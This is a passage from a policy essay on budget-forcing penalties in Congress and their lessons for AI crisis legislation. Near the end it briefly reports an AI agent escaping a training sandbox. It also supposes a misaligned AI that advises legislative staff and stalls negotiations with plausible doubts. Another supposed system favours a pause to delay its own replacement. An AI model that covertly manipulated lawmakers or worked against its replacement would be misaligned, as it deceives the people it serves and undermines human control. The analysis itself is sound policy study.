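Congress also ignored some of Gramm's advice. He wanted any penalty to start immediately and be hard to escape. Irving added that it should be painful enough that nobody would choose it, but not too severe to be credible. CRFB's *Senate Finance Committee Discusses Enforcement Mechanisms*, published the same day, favored one penalty to force a budget deal and then another to enforce it.

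### The cases compared

The table compares the supercommittee with nine other cases. Two of them had no penalty, and two mainly enforced rules Congress had already adopted, but these cases help show which features matter.

| Case | Who is hurt | How soon | How Congress can cancel it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, 1985 | Defense and unprotected domestic programs | Each autumn | Raise the deficit targets or use favorable forecasts | Congress missed the targets and replaced the law in 1990 |
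| Budget Enforcement Act, 1990 | Programs in the category that broke its limit | Soon after each session | Pass a new law or label spending an emergency | Limits mostly held until the late 1990s |
| Medicare funding warning, 2003 | Nobody | No penalty | Suspend the special procedure | No law passed in response |
| Pay-as-you-go cuts, 2010 | Medicare providers and unprotected benefit programs | Soon after each session | Exempt a law or erase the balance | No cuts ordered |
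| Supercommittee, 2011 | Defense and unprotected domestic programs | 13 months after the deadline | Pass a new law | No deal |
| Expiring tax cuts, 2012 | Nearly all taxpayers | On 1 January 2013 | Pass a new law | A deal on the day |
| Threat to congressional pay, 2013 | Members of Congress | Within about ten weeks | Each chamber passes its own budget | Both passed budgets, but not the same one |
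| Joint committees, 2018 | Nobody | No penalty | Not applicable | Neither committee approved a bill |
| 1 percent cut, 2023 law | Agencies with yearly funding | After 30 April | Pass full-year funding | Congress passed funding in time, for two years |
| Government shutdown, 2025 | Federal workers and people who rely on them | Immediately | Pass temporary funding | Temporary funding after 42 days |

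### Gramm-Rudman-Hollings and its replacement

Gramm-Rudman-Hollings set a limit on the deficit that fell each year from 1986 to 1991, when the budget was supposed to balance. If forecasts showed that Congress would miss a target, automatic cuts would make up the difference, half from defense and half from other programs.

Gramm gave his law a "qualified yes," citing a drop in federal spending growth from 11.1 percent in 1985 to 1.4 percent in 1987 and a drop in the deficit from 5.1 percent of the economy to 2.8 percent in 1989. Van de Water told the Senate Finance Committee that the 1991 deficit, which should have been zero, was 4.5 percent of the economy. Each man chose a year that helped his case, since the economy was growing in 1989 and a recession had raised the deficit by 1991.

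The law was easy to evade. The written testimony *Paul Van de Water, Senior Fellow, on Budget Enforcement Mechanisms* describes how administrations used optimistic forecasts to make the gap look smaller. They and Congress then sold assets, moved organizations out of the official budget or raised the targets. Irving blamed part of the problem on a yearly snapshot of the deficit. Congress could delay a payment until the next fiscal year to meet one target, and then move the payment date back again.

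The cuts also penalized people who were not at fault. They applied whether Congress or a recession had caused the deficit. Irving told the senators that the subcommittees that write spending bills faced an almost perfect prisoner's dilemma, in which everybody would gain from cooperation but each does better by cheating. If total spending was too high, the cuts hit every subcommittee's bill, so a subcommittee that had stayed within its limit could lose money twice, first by holding down its own spending and then through the cuts.

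The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 corrected this. It capped discretionary spending and required Congress to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefit increases. Automatic cuts would fall on the part of the budget that broke its limit, and a recession alone would not trigger them. Irving and Van de Water both judged the law a success within its limits. Their evidence that it is easier to enforce an existing agreement than to force a new one comes mainly from comparing this law with Gramm-Rudman-Hollings. Van de Water also quoted Robert Reischauer, a former CBO director, who reached the same conclusion in 1993. Joyce and Meyers later took the same sentence from a CBO report of that year, so the conclusion has less independent support than its repetition suggests.

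The comparison also leaves out how the 1990 agreement came about. That summer, Gramm-Rudman-Hollings called for automatic cuts of roughly $85 billion in one year, which would have reduced most of the programs it covered by about a third. President George H. W. Bush had promised not to raise taxes, but he and the Democratic Congress negotiated a deal that raised them. The House rejected the first version in October, and the government briefly shut down before Congress passed another.

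The 1990 budget agreement is the best evidence that a penalty can force a large deal. The automatic cuts threatened that year equaled about 1.4 percent of the economy, twice the yearly size of those threatened in 2011, and they were weeks away instead of more than a year. But a weakening economy and other pressures also encouraged a deal, and the parties were less divided than they later became. Joyce and Meyers doubt that the law's procedures caused the savings, because Congress would not have created them unless it already wanted to reduce deficits.

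The 1990 deal may also have made later ones harder. Joyce and Meyers write that Bush may have lost the presidency because of it, and that Democrats lost the House in 1994 after passing their own deficit plan without Republican help. Each party concluded that voters punish parties for reducing deficits. The 1990 limits held only while both parties wanted lower deficits. When surpluses arrived in the late 1990s, Congress began to evade the limits, and it let nearly all of them expire in the early 2000s.

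### Expiring tax cuts in January 2013

The expiry of the Bush tax cuts did more to force a deal than the automatic spending cuts due at the same time. Rates were about to rise for nearly everyone who paid income tax. The Senate passed a compromise by 89 votes to 8 in the early hours of 1 January 2013, and the House followed that night by 257 to 167, with 85 Republicans in favor and most opposed. The law made the lower rates permanent for couples earning up to $450,000 and let the top rate rise for those who earned more. Obama had wanted the threshold set at $250,000.

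The expiry had several advantages over the supercommittee's penalty. It took effect at the deadline, and neither party wanted taxes to rise on the middle class. The election was over, so the parties could no longer wait for its result. Republicans could also tell voters they were restoring tax cuts for most families, which is the kind of excuse Gramm had in mind.

The parties' agreement, however, mostly canceled the penalty. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) puts the law's ten-year cost at $3.9 trillion, compared with letting all the tax cuts lapse. The law raised roughly $600 billion more than extending all the tax cuts would have, which was less than the $800 billion that Boehner had discussed with Obama in 2011. It contained no large trade of taxes for Medicare or Social Security savings, and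 it delayed the automatic spending cuts by two months.

Other tax deadlines ended differently. The same Bush tax cuts had been due to expire at the end of 2010, just after Republicans won the House. Congress extended them for two years and added unemployment benefits and a payroll tax cut. Many of the tax cuts that Republicans passed in 2017 were due to expire after 2025. In *Dynamic Legislation*, Kysar (2019) expected another crisis like the one in 2012. But Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers in 2025 and extended the tax cuts in July without Democratic votes.

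An approaching tax increase put pressure on Congress each time, but it led to a lasting compromise between the parties only once. In 2010 both parties could accept a delay, and in 2025 one party could pass a bill without the other's votes.

### Penalties with modest demands

The 2013 threat to congressional pay also appears to have worked. House Republicans were angry that the Senate had not passed a budget resolution, a yearly plan for taxes and spending, since 2009. They attached the threat to a law that suspended the debt limit. If either chamber had not passed a budget resolution by 15 April, its members' pay would go into an escrow account until it passed one or that Congress ended. Holding the money back instead of cutting it was meant to avoid the constitutional ban on changing members' pay before an election.

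Each chamber passed a budget resolution in March, so no member lost pay. But the Republican House and the Democratic Senate could each meet the demand by passing its own plan, without agreeing with the other, and their plans were far apart. Senate Democrats had said before the threat became law that they would write a budget that year. The threat may have hurried them, but it did not produce a bargain between the parties.

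The debt-limit law of 2023 used a penalty to make Congress finish its spending bills for 2024 and 2025. If any part of the government was still running on temporary funding on 1 January, new caps would limit spending to 1 percent below the 2023 level. The Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration as a Budget Enforcement Process* (2025) explains that automatic cuts would enforce those caps if temporary funding was still in place on 30 April.

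For 2024, the penalty would have lowered the defense cap from about $886 billion to $850 billion. It would have raised the cap on other programs from $704 billion to $736 billion, but a side agreement had promised those programs about $70 billion beyond the original cap, so they stood to lose too. Congress finished the 2024 spending bills in March. In March of the next year, it passed a law that mostly continued existing funding through the end of the fiscal year.

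Unlike the 2011 penalty, the 1 percent cut was small, it came a few months after the missed deadline, and Congress could avoid it by doing exactly what the law required. Its effect is hard to measure because temporary funding was also running out each March, and the government would have shut down without a new law. Congress also had to fund agencies for only a few more months, which it would have had to do anyway.

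### Pay-as-you-go cuts that never happen

The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 is supposed to stop new tax and mandatory spending laws from adding to the deficit. OMB keeps two running totals of these laws' average yearly cost, one over five years and the other over ten. If either total is a net cost when a session of Congress ends, the president must order enough cuts in unprotected mandatory programs to offset the larger total.

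No president has ever ordered these cuts. The Congressional Research Service counts 82 laws whose costs Congress has wholly or partly excluded since 2010, and five that erased existing balances. Together, these steps removed $17.1 trillion from the ten-year total. The largest single exclusion was for the tax deal of January 2013, which also delayed the automatic cuts triggered by the supercommittee's failure.

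The 2025 tax law shows that the threatened cuts had become far too large to carry out. CBO (2025) estimated that the law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years and require cuts of $415 billion in 2026. Medicare could lose at most 4 percent, or $45 billion. For the remaining $370 billion, OMB could find only about $120 billion in programs open to cuts. Canceling all of that funding and making the full Medicare cut would have achieved only about 40 percent of the required total.

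Republicans had passed the tax law through reconciliation, which lets a simple majority of senators pass certain budget bills. A clause exempting the law from pay-as-you-go might have broken the limits on what such a bill can contain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation*. Republicans therefore needed a separate bill that could survive a filibuster, which gave Democrats a chance to demand something in return. The Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to ‘erase’ $3.4 trillion in deficits* (2025) reported that the provision went into the funding deal that ended that autumn's shutdown. The provision set both balances to zero, and OMB's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) confirmed that there would be no cuts.

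Democrats had little reason to let the pay-as-you-go cuts happen, because the largest would have fallen on Medicare. They had also avoided such cuts after passing the 2021 pandemic relief law on their own. CRFB's *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard* lists that law among those whose costs Congress first postponed and then erased. The supercommittee's cuts divided the parties over what to restore, but both parties have wanted the pay-as-you-go penalty canceled, and they can cancel it with a sentence in a bill that has to pass anyway.

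### Committees and deadlines without a penalty

In two other cases, Congress created a special procedure but attached no penalty. Under a 2003 law, Medicare's trustees issue a funding warning if they project in two consecutive reports that general tax revenue will soon cover more than 45 percent of the program's costs. The president must then propose a remedy, and Congress is supposed to consider it quickly. After the first warning, in 2007, George W. Bush sent Congress a proposal. The House voted in 2008 to suspend the fast procedure, and Congress did not pass the proposal. Congress has not passed a law in response to later warnings either.

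In 2018 Congress set up two joint committees, one to improve the budget process and the other to rescue failing pension plans. Each had 16 members, divided evenly by party and chamber, and a deadline of 30 November. Neither approved a bill, and in 2021 Democrats passed a pension rescue without Republican votes.

The budget-process committee, which Joyce and Meyers followed closely, mainly proposed that Congress adopt a budget resolution every two years instead of every year. Seven members voted for the final bill, five voted against, and four Democrats voted "present." The bill needed a majority of each party's members, but only two of the eight Democrats supported it. It would also have failed under the supercommittee's rule, which required a majority of all members.

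Near the end, Democrats worried about what the Senate would do with the bill. It needed 60 votes just to come to the floor, and senators could then amend it. Some Democrats feared that McConnell would use this stage for a procedural trick. The supercommittee's guaranteed vote would have addressed that worry, so this case somewhat supports that part of the 2011 design.

Joyce and Meyers also note that the committee faced no consequences if it failed. Still, its members could not agree on a fairly minor change in procedure, which suggests that distrust can stop a bipartisan committee even when taxes and Medicare are not at stake. At least half of the members supported new penalties for late budgets, such as canceling recesses or banning travel, but no penalty won a majority of both parties.

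### The shutdown of 2025

Most of the automatic penalties described so far were slow, narrow or easy to cancel. A government shutdown, by contrast, stops much of an agency's work as soon as its funding lapses, and only a new law can restart it. If the supercommittee failed because its penalty was too mild and came too late, a shutdown should be more likely to force agreement.

Funding lapsed on 1 October 2025. Republicans wanted to extend existing spending for a few weeks but needed Democratic votes in the Senate. Democrats demanded an extension of health-insurance subsidies due to expire at the end of the year. By November the shutdown had disrupted food aid, and the government had ordered airlines to cut flights. The lapse was longer than any before it, lasting 42 days according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L.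 119-37)* (2025).

The shutdown ended when a few Senate Democrats accepted a deal. Congress passed three of the twelve yearly spending bills and funded everything else until 30 January 2026. Democrats got a promise of a Senate vote on extending the subsidies, but the extension failed in December. The penalty had forced the parties to reopen the government, but they had not settled the dispute that closed it. Joyce and Meyers describe the 35-day shutdown of 2018–19 in similar terms.

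The threat of a shutdown may fail to force agreement partly because legislators can survive the blame. In *Radical Reform of the Federal Budget Process*, Criscitello, DeSeve and colleagues (2026) argue that politicians use budget standoffs to impress primary voters and face few clear electoral penalties for failing to pass budgets on time. A shutdown can badly hurt federal workers and people who depend on food aid while doing much less harm to the people who decide when to end it.

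Ideological distance between the parties matters too. In *Political Bargaining and the Timing of Congressional Appropriations*, Woon and Anderson (2012) studied spending bills for fiscal years 1977 to 2009 and found that Congress passed them sooner when key players were closer ideologically. Every bill had a yearly deadline, so the presence or absence of a deadline cannot explain the differences in delay. Woon and Anderson also found longer delays after elections, which fits poorly with the theory that elections make agreement easier. But they measured how long Congress took, so their study cannot show whether greater distance makes a large bargain impossible.

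### Should Congress create its own crises?

In *Legislating Crisis* (2017), the law professor David Kamin offers a modest defense of these devices. He argues that a threatened crisis can give Congress a timetable, help it enforce earlier deals and save it from specifying every future decision in advance. He considers the threat worthwhile only if the resulting laws are valuable enough to justify preparing for the crisis and risking that it will happen. He also argues that Congress should use a small threat if it would produce the same action as a large one.

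By this test, Kamin rejects the debt limit because default is too dangerous. He tentatively accepts government shutdowns and a modified version of sequestration, but most favors withholding congressional pay. The pay threat of 2013 fits his argument well because it did the public almost no harm, but Congress had to do very little to avoid the penalty. He wrote before the long shutdowns of 2018–19 and 2025, which make his support for shutdowns harder to defend.

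Roy Meyers, a political scientist who also studied the 2018 committee, thinks the whole approach rested on flawed logic and did substantial damage. In *The Implosion of the Federal Budget Process* (2014), he blames advocates of lower deficits for promoting "action-forcing mechanisms" in the belief that these would commit Congress to better policies. *How to Make Budget Process Reform Politically Feasible* (2016) recommends offering legislators benefits, such as guaranteed influence over spending, instead of threatening them.

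The Budget Control Act barely tested that idea, because its one reward was some extra borrowing authority for a larger deal.

In his Brookings essay, Philip Wallach compares automatic cuts to a 1978 amendment that simply banned deficits from 1981 onward. Congress repeated the ban twice, then softened it to a "commitment" to balanced budgets. That commitment remains in law, but Congress has run deficits in nearly every year since. Ho likewise argues in the Tulsa Law Review that such commitments are presented as binding on Congress when they aren't.

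No Congress can bind the next, but automatic cuts have more force than a bare promise. Congress could ignore the 1978 ban on deficits by doing nothing, whereas stopping the 2013 cuts required a new law that neither party could pass alone. Pay-as-you-go looks much more like the 1978 ban, because the parties routinely cancel its cuts together.

Kysar, a law professor, accepts that Congress needs ways to overcome gridlock. She distinguishes procedures that remove obstacles to a vote from "prompting legislation," which threatens Congress with an expiry date or a penalty. The supercommittee had both. She prefers "dynamic legislation," which adjusts a policy automatically as conditions change, the way tax brackets already rise with inflation. Prompting legislation makes it hard for businesses and agencies to plan, because they don't know whether Congress will act in time. A formula is more predictable,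 but legislators first have to agree on it, and if the supercommittee's members had agreed on how taxes and Medicare should adjust to rising debt, they would have had a deal.

Another alternative is to make failure less harmful. Louk and Gamage (2014), in *Preventing Government Shutdowns*, propose that funding continue automatically when a budget is late, as it does in Wisconsin and Rhode Island. This fallback is meant to be tolerable rather than painful. They think legislators probably don't need the threat of a shutdown to compromise. But the party that prefers existing policy could refuse to negotiate, which is another form of Van de Water's objection.

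### Why politicians choose triggers anyway

If forcing penalties work so poorly, politicians may have other reasons for using them. Weaver (1989), in *Setting and Firing Policy Triggers*, argues that automatic triggers help politicians reduce conflict, bind their successors and avoid blame. The Budget Control Act did some of this by letting politicians raise the debt limit without settling the dispute over taxes. When the cuts took effect, each party could blame the other or the formula. Weaver also warns that triggers encourage politicians to manipulate the statistics that set them off, as administrations did with their deficit forecasts under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings.

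The economists Facundo Piguillem and Alessandro Riboni suggest that budget rules can be more useful as bargaining chips. In *Fiscal Rules as Bargaining Chips* (2021), they model rules that the parties can waive if both agree. The party in power needs the opposition's consent, and the opposition demands spending it wants in return. In their model, this bargaining reduces the buildup of debt, so a rule can matter even if the parties waive it every time. They find that harsh rules, such as one that shuts down the government, work best when the parties are far apart, while milder limits work better when they are closer.

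The laws that raised the spending caps between 2013 and 2019 partly fit this model, because neither party could raise the caps alone. But the parties reached agreement by increasing spending on both sides' priorities, and nobody knows whether deficits would have been larger without the caps. In 2025 Democrats had similar leverage when Republicans needed to erase the pay-as-you-go balance, but they seem to have gained little from it. The model's argument for harsh rules also looks weaker if the parties often let the harm happen before they settle, as they did in the shutdown.

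### What separates the successes from the failures

Penalties worked most clearly when Congress had to do little more than take the step that lifted them. Congress could avoid the 1 percent cut by funding the government, and each chamber could protect its pay by passing its own budget. In January 2013 the parties had to agree on which tax cuts to keep, and doing so ended most of the tax increase. The supercommittee, however, had to settle taxes, Medicare and other programs together, while Congress could later loosen the automatic cuts without settling any of them.

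Agreement was also more likely when the harm was imminent, both parties disliked it, and neither could cancel it alone or expect better terms by waiting. The expiring tax cuts met those conditions after the 2012 election. The pay-as-you-go cuts did not, because both parties were willing to cancel them. The 2025 shutdown met most of them but produced only a narrow agreement after six weeks of harm.

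A better design might therefore have helped the supercommittee reach a small deal, perhaps one close to the Republicans' last $643 billion package with some new revenue added. The case that it would have produced the large trade of taxes for benefit savings is much weaker. Only the 1990 agreement resembles a trade on that scale made under threat of a penalty, and Joyce and Meyers would credit it to a shared wish to reduce deficits rather than to the penalty.

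Ten cases are too few to separate these influences. All come from one legislature, several involved the same leaders, and most had more than one deadline at the same time. They are not a random sample, and whether a case counts as a success depends on what the lawmakers who wrote the penalty wanted. The 1990 agreement is the only large bargain among them.

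## What the case means for forcing devices in an AI crisis

A serious accident or attack involving AI could leave a legislature with a few weeks to settle rules it had argued over for years, and a device like the supercommittee might look attractive. The facts in this section about AI commitments, laws and proposals come from company documents, official statements and reporting. The comparisons with 2011 are inferences, and the AI committee described here and its numbers are hypothetical.

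Much depends on the no-deal outcome, which is what each side expects to happen if it refuses to agree. In 2011 Congress chose a painful one. It could instead have chosen a safe fallback that people can tolerate, like the automatic funding that Louk and Gamage propose for late budgets.

### Promises to stop at a threshold

Some AI companies have promised to hold back a model if it becomes dangerous before they can make it safe. Holden Karnofsky described the general form of these promises in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain protections ready. In the version in *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, development or deployment must halt until those protections are ready. Karnofsky presented the approach as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing AI unnecessarily. In *A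 Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he described six capabilities that might justify such commitments.

An if-then commitment is closer to an enforcing penalty than to a forcing one, because the company has already said what it will do when a model reaches the threshold, so nobody has to negotiate a deal at that point. Stopping is also a safe fallback, at least for everyone except the company and its customers.

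Anthropic, which develops Claude, adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, says in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* that it will not deploy very capable models until it has built sufficient safeguards.

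Competition weakened both promises. Under its framework, OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" from its policy (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

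In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it was reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports with outside review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps all these sections. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

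These promises were much easier to cancel than the automatic cuts, because a company can rewrite its own policy. A company that stops alone also falls behind its rivals, whose models still pose a danger.

Companies do sometimes stop anyway. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, which is an isolated test environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost." But it decided to pause only after the escape, and a threshold is meant to settle such decisions beforehand.

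### Dates that legislators moved

Laws are harder to change than company policies, yet legislators have postponed two of the best-known AI laws before their main rules applied.

The European Union's AI Act was to apply most of its rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026. That date was supposed to give companies time to comply and standards bodies time to write the technical standards companies would follow. The standards were late, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules to as late as December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. EU lawmakers postponed the start date before August 2026.

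Colorado's AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, came closer to a forcing device. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations in May 2024 and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. That deadline put pressure on them to agree on a revision. They failed to agree in their regular 2025 session and again in a special session that August, when they moved the date to 30 June 2026 instead.

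Delay was the easiest thing to agree on in both cases, as it was in January 2013, when Congress postponed the automatic cuts for two months. The postponements may still have been sensible, since companies cannot follow unfinished standards. But a legislator who expects a postponement has less reason to compromise before the deadline.

### The proposals of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligent AI can surpass human capabilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Constantin points out that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would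 happen to a company that broke the rules.

A White House accord has deadlines but commits companies to less. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed it in September 2026 and agreed on the deadlines in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have independent board committees review compliance by then, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

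Each company can meet these deadlines without agreeing with the others, just as the House and Senate could each protect their members' pay in 2013 by passing their own budget. The companies may well hire their auditors on time, but that would be weak evidence that they could agree on costly limits. Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups had asked the Senate for binding standards, arguing that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to."

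The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would be binding. It would include civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger," according to Jacobs's office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the discussion draft would also let CAISI, a federal center for AI standards, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

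Another bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. The proposals differ in what would follow from inaction:

| Proposal | If the parties do not agree to it | If they adopt it but nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capability limits | Each company sets its own limits | Unclear, because the proposal names no checker or consequence |
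| White House accord | Already signed | A deadline passes, and the pledges remain voluntary |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Current rules continue | For most of the first 18 months, work continues unless the Commerce Secretary orders a halt |
| MONITOR Act | Current rules continue | New advanced models stay unreleased |

Of the four, only the MONITOR Act clearly makes caution the default if no one acts. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, so the change may be smaller than it looks. As they describe it, the approval requirement also covers release but not training, so it would not have applied to the agent that escaped at OpenAI, which was still in a training sandbox.

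A July 2026 bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Like the SAFE AI Act's emergency powers, the bill would rely on an official's decision. An official can respond to facts that legislators did not foresee, but if the official hesitates, the model keeps running.

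### A hypothetical committee with 30 days

Suppose an AI system has disabled a regional power grid. Congress gives twelve legislators 30 days to agree on limits for training large models, and guarantees their bill a vote. A plan needs seven of their votes, but six want strict limits and six want loose ones.

Congress could choose one of two outcomes to take effect if it reaches no deal. Under a forcing penalty, all large commercial AI services, including those that hospitals and banks use, would shut down on day 31 until Congress passed a law, though companies could still train new models. Under a safe fallback, existing services would continue, but nobody in the country could train a model using more than a set amount of computing power until Congress passed a law.

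The table gives each side's invented ratings, compared with letting training continue without new limits:

| Outcome | Strict side | Loose side |
|---|---|---|
| Training continues without new limits | 0 | 0 |
| Compromise limits | +3 | −4 |
| Shutdown of AI services | −10 | −10 |
| Pause on the largest training runs | +4 | −6 |

Under the threat of a shutdown, the strict side would sign the compromise however likely it thought the shutdown was. The loose side's ratings match those in the running example, so it would sign only if it thought the shutdown was more than 40 percent likely. Otherwise it would hold out for looser limits, and it might get them, because the strict side fears the shutdown too.

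The pause works differently because one side likes it. If *q* is the probability that the pause takes effect and lasts, the loose side expects to lose 6 × *q* by refusing the compromise, so it signs only if *q* is above 67 percent. The strict side expects to gain 4 × *q* by refusing, so it signs only if *q* is below 75 percent. Both sign only in the narrow range between 67 and 75 percent. If the pause is certain, the strict side will demand a tougher deal. A deal worth +4.5 to the strict side and −5.5 to the loose side would still be better for both than the pause.

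The pause is therefore less likely than a believable shutdown to produce this compromise. Its advantage is that the largest training runs stop if the talks fail.

Critics of the 2011 design would welcome the 30-day limit, which removes the long delay before the penalty, but they would doubt that the shutdown could last. Congress would probably exempt hospitals at least as quickly as it ended the flight delays of 2013, and banks and schools would then ask for the same treatment. If Congress canceled the shutdown altogether, training would continue with no new limits, despite the incident. A pause in training would visibly hurt fewer people, because few would miss a model that did not yet exist. AI companies would lobby hard to end the pause, but the strict side could block repeal, much as divided government protected the automatic cuts in 2013.

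If the two sides were too far apart, neither design would produce a deal. Suppose the strict side would accept only limits that the loose side rates at −12. The loose side would refuse even if the shutdown were certain, and the country would lose its AI services without getting any limits on training. The talks would also fail with the pause, but nobody could start the largest training runs while the argument went on.

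The view that failure suits the parties is most troubling for the pause, because the strict side can get +4 by doing nothing. Van de Water raised the same objection in 2011 to a penalty without taxes. Under the shutdown, neither side gains directly from failure, though one side might risk failure if it expected voters to blame the other. If the loose side expects Congress to cancel the shutdown, it gains from every month of delay, because companies can build more capable models before any limits apply.

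### Who benefits from deadlock

Anyone who prefers the no-deal outcome only has to prevent agreement, which doesn't take a majority or a plan of their own, as some health lobbyists understood in 2011. On the hypothetical committee, keeping six members united against every compromise is enough.

A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would have the same opportunity. Suppose staff for the loose side's members use such a system to analyze evidence and draft amendments, which gives it influence over that side, and suppose its goals favor more computing power or more capable successors. If Congress seems likely to cancel the shutdown, deadlock would let training continue without limits. The system could raise a new doubt about the evidence each day and find a flaw in every draft until the 30 days ran out. Each piece of advice might be accurate and look like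 ordinary caution.

If the pause were the fallback, deadlock would stop the training runs that this system favors. To keep them going, the system would have to help win seven votes for loose limits, then majorities in both chambers and the president's signature. It could also work for repeal or help a company evade the pause. All of these are harder than stalling, and some would be easier to notice.

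A different system, one already in wide use, might prefer the pause if it delayed the model meant to replace it. If that system had influence over the strict side, it too would only need to prevent agreement. A fallback therefore has to be safe even if somebody deliberately brings it about. Before choosing one, legislators could ask which people, companies, states or AI systems would gain from each no-deal outcome.

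### How an AI crisis would differ from 2011

The debt grew slowly enough for Congress to fail in 2011 and return to the subject in 2013. AI may leave less time for a second attempt, which is why Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay its biggest problem. The fallback, a pause on training above a fixed size, also weakens over time as better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power.

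The facts would also be harder to establish. The supercommittee's members argued over baselines, but they had CBO's estimates, and outsiders could convert one party's figures into the other's. No measure of AI danger is as widely accepted as those estimates. OpenAI suggests tracking capability with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Two honest experts could agree on a model's perplexity and still disagree about whether people can monitor it.

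People can also dispute whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that somebody writing thresholds in 2020 might have included apparently deceptive or misaligned behavior, and that AI models have since shown it or come close. It concludes that companies should pause now. A company could reply that early signs of deception in tests are not the danger such a threshold was meant to catch. A committee with 30 days could spend most of that time on this question, and much of the evidence would come from companies with a stake in the answer.

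In 2011 Congress and the president controlled both the deal and the penalty. AI companies would be parties to the dispute in a way that hospitals and defense contractors were not, because they own the models and know the most about them. They also help write the rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another bill in Congress, and warned that it could block stronger regulation later. A company's draft can still be useful to a committee short of time and expertise, but the committee would need someone independent to check it.

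An American pause would not bind developers in China, and a foreign government that wanted to catch up might welcome either the pause or a long deadlock. Some American legislators who favored strict domestic limits might therefore reject a pause that applied only in the United States. Constantin reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that countries should adopt shared standards for advanced AI. An agreement on such standards would address the problem but would probably take much longer than 30 days to reach.

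### The case against automatic measures

Legislators write the rule for an automatic measure before they know what the crisis will be. If someone used an existing model to attack the power grid, a pause on training larger models would do little about it. The pause could also delay models that help defenders; OpenAI argues that AI is improving the country's ability to resist cyberattacks. The pause would stop harmless research if its threshold were too low, and might have no effect if it were too high.

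A wider pause would be difficult to enforce. *Governance of superintelligence*, an OpenAI statement by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail. Altman and Brockman have since written that they would rather never build it than give up human control. The two statements are compatible, because being willing to stop doesn't make it possible to stop everyone else. Some people would consider surveillance on that scale a serious harm in itself, and a pause that only law-abiding companies observed could leave others in the lead.

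Haste is a particular danger with a forcing penalty, because any agreement, good or bad, avoids the penalty. A committee desperate to avoid a shutdown could set limits just above what the companies already planned to train and claim success, much as the supercommittee could have used favorable accounting. If the committee's bill had the same protection as the supercommittee's, neither chamber could amend it, so a technical mistake would become law unless members rejected the whole bill. A safe fallback reduces the pressure to accept a bad deal, because members can let the deadline pass without causing a disaster.

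But a tolerable fallback may last much longer than anybody intended, as the automatic cuts to mandatory programs have. In the hypothetical, the strict side could prolong the pause by refusing every replacement, even after researchers had solved the problem that justified the pause. The losses would include medical and scientific advances that never happened, which nobody could count.

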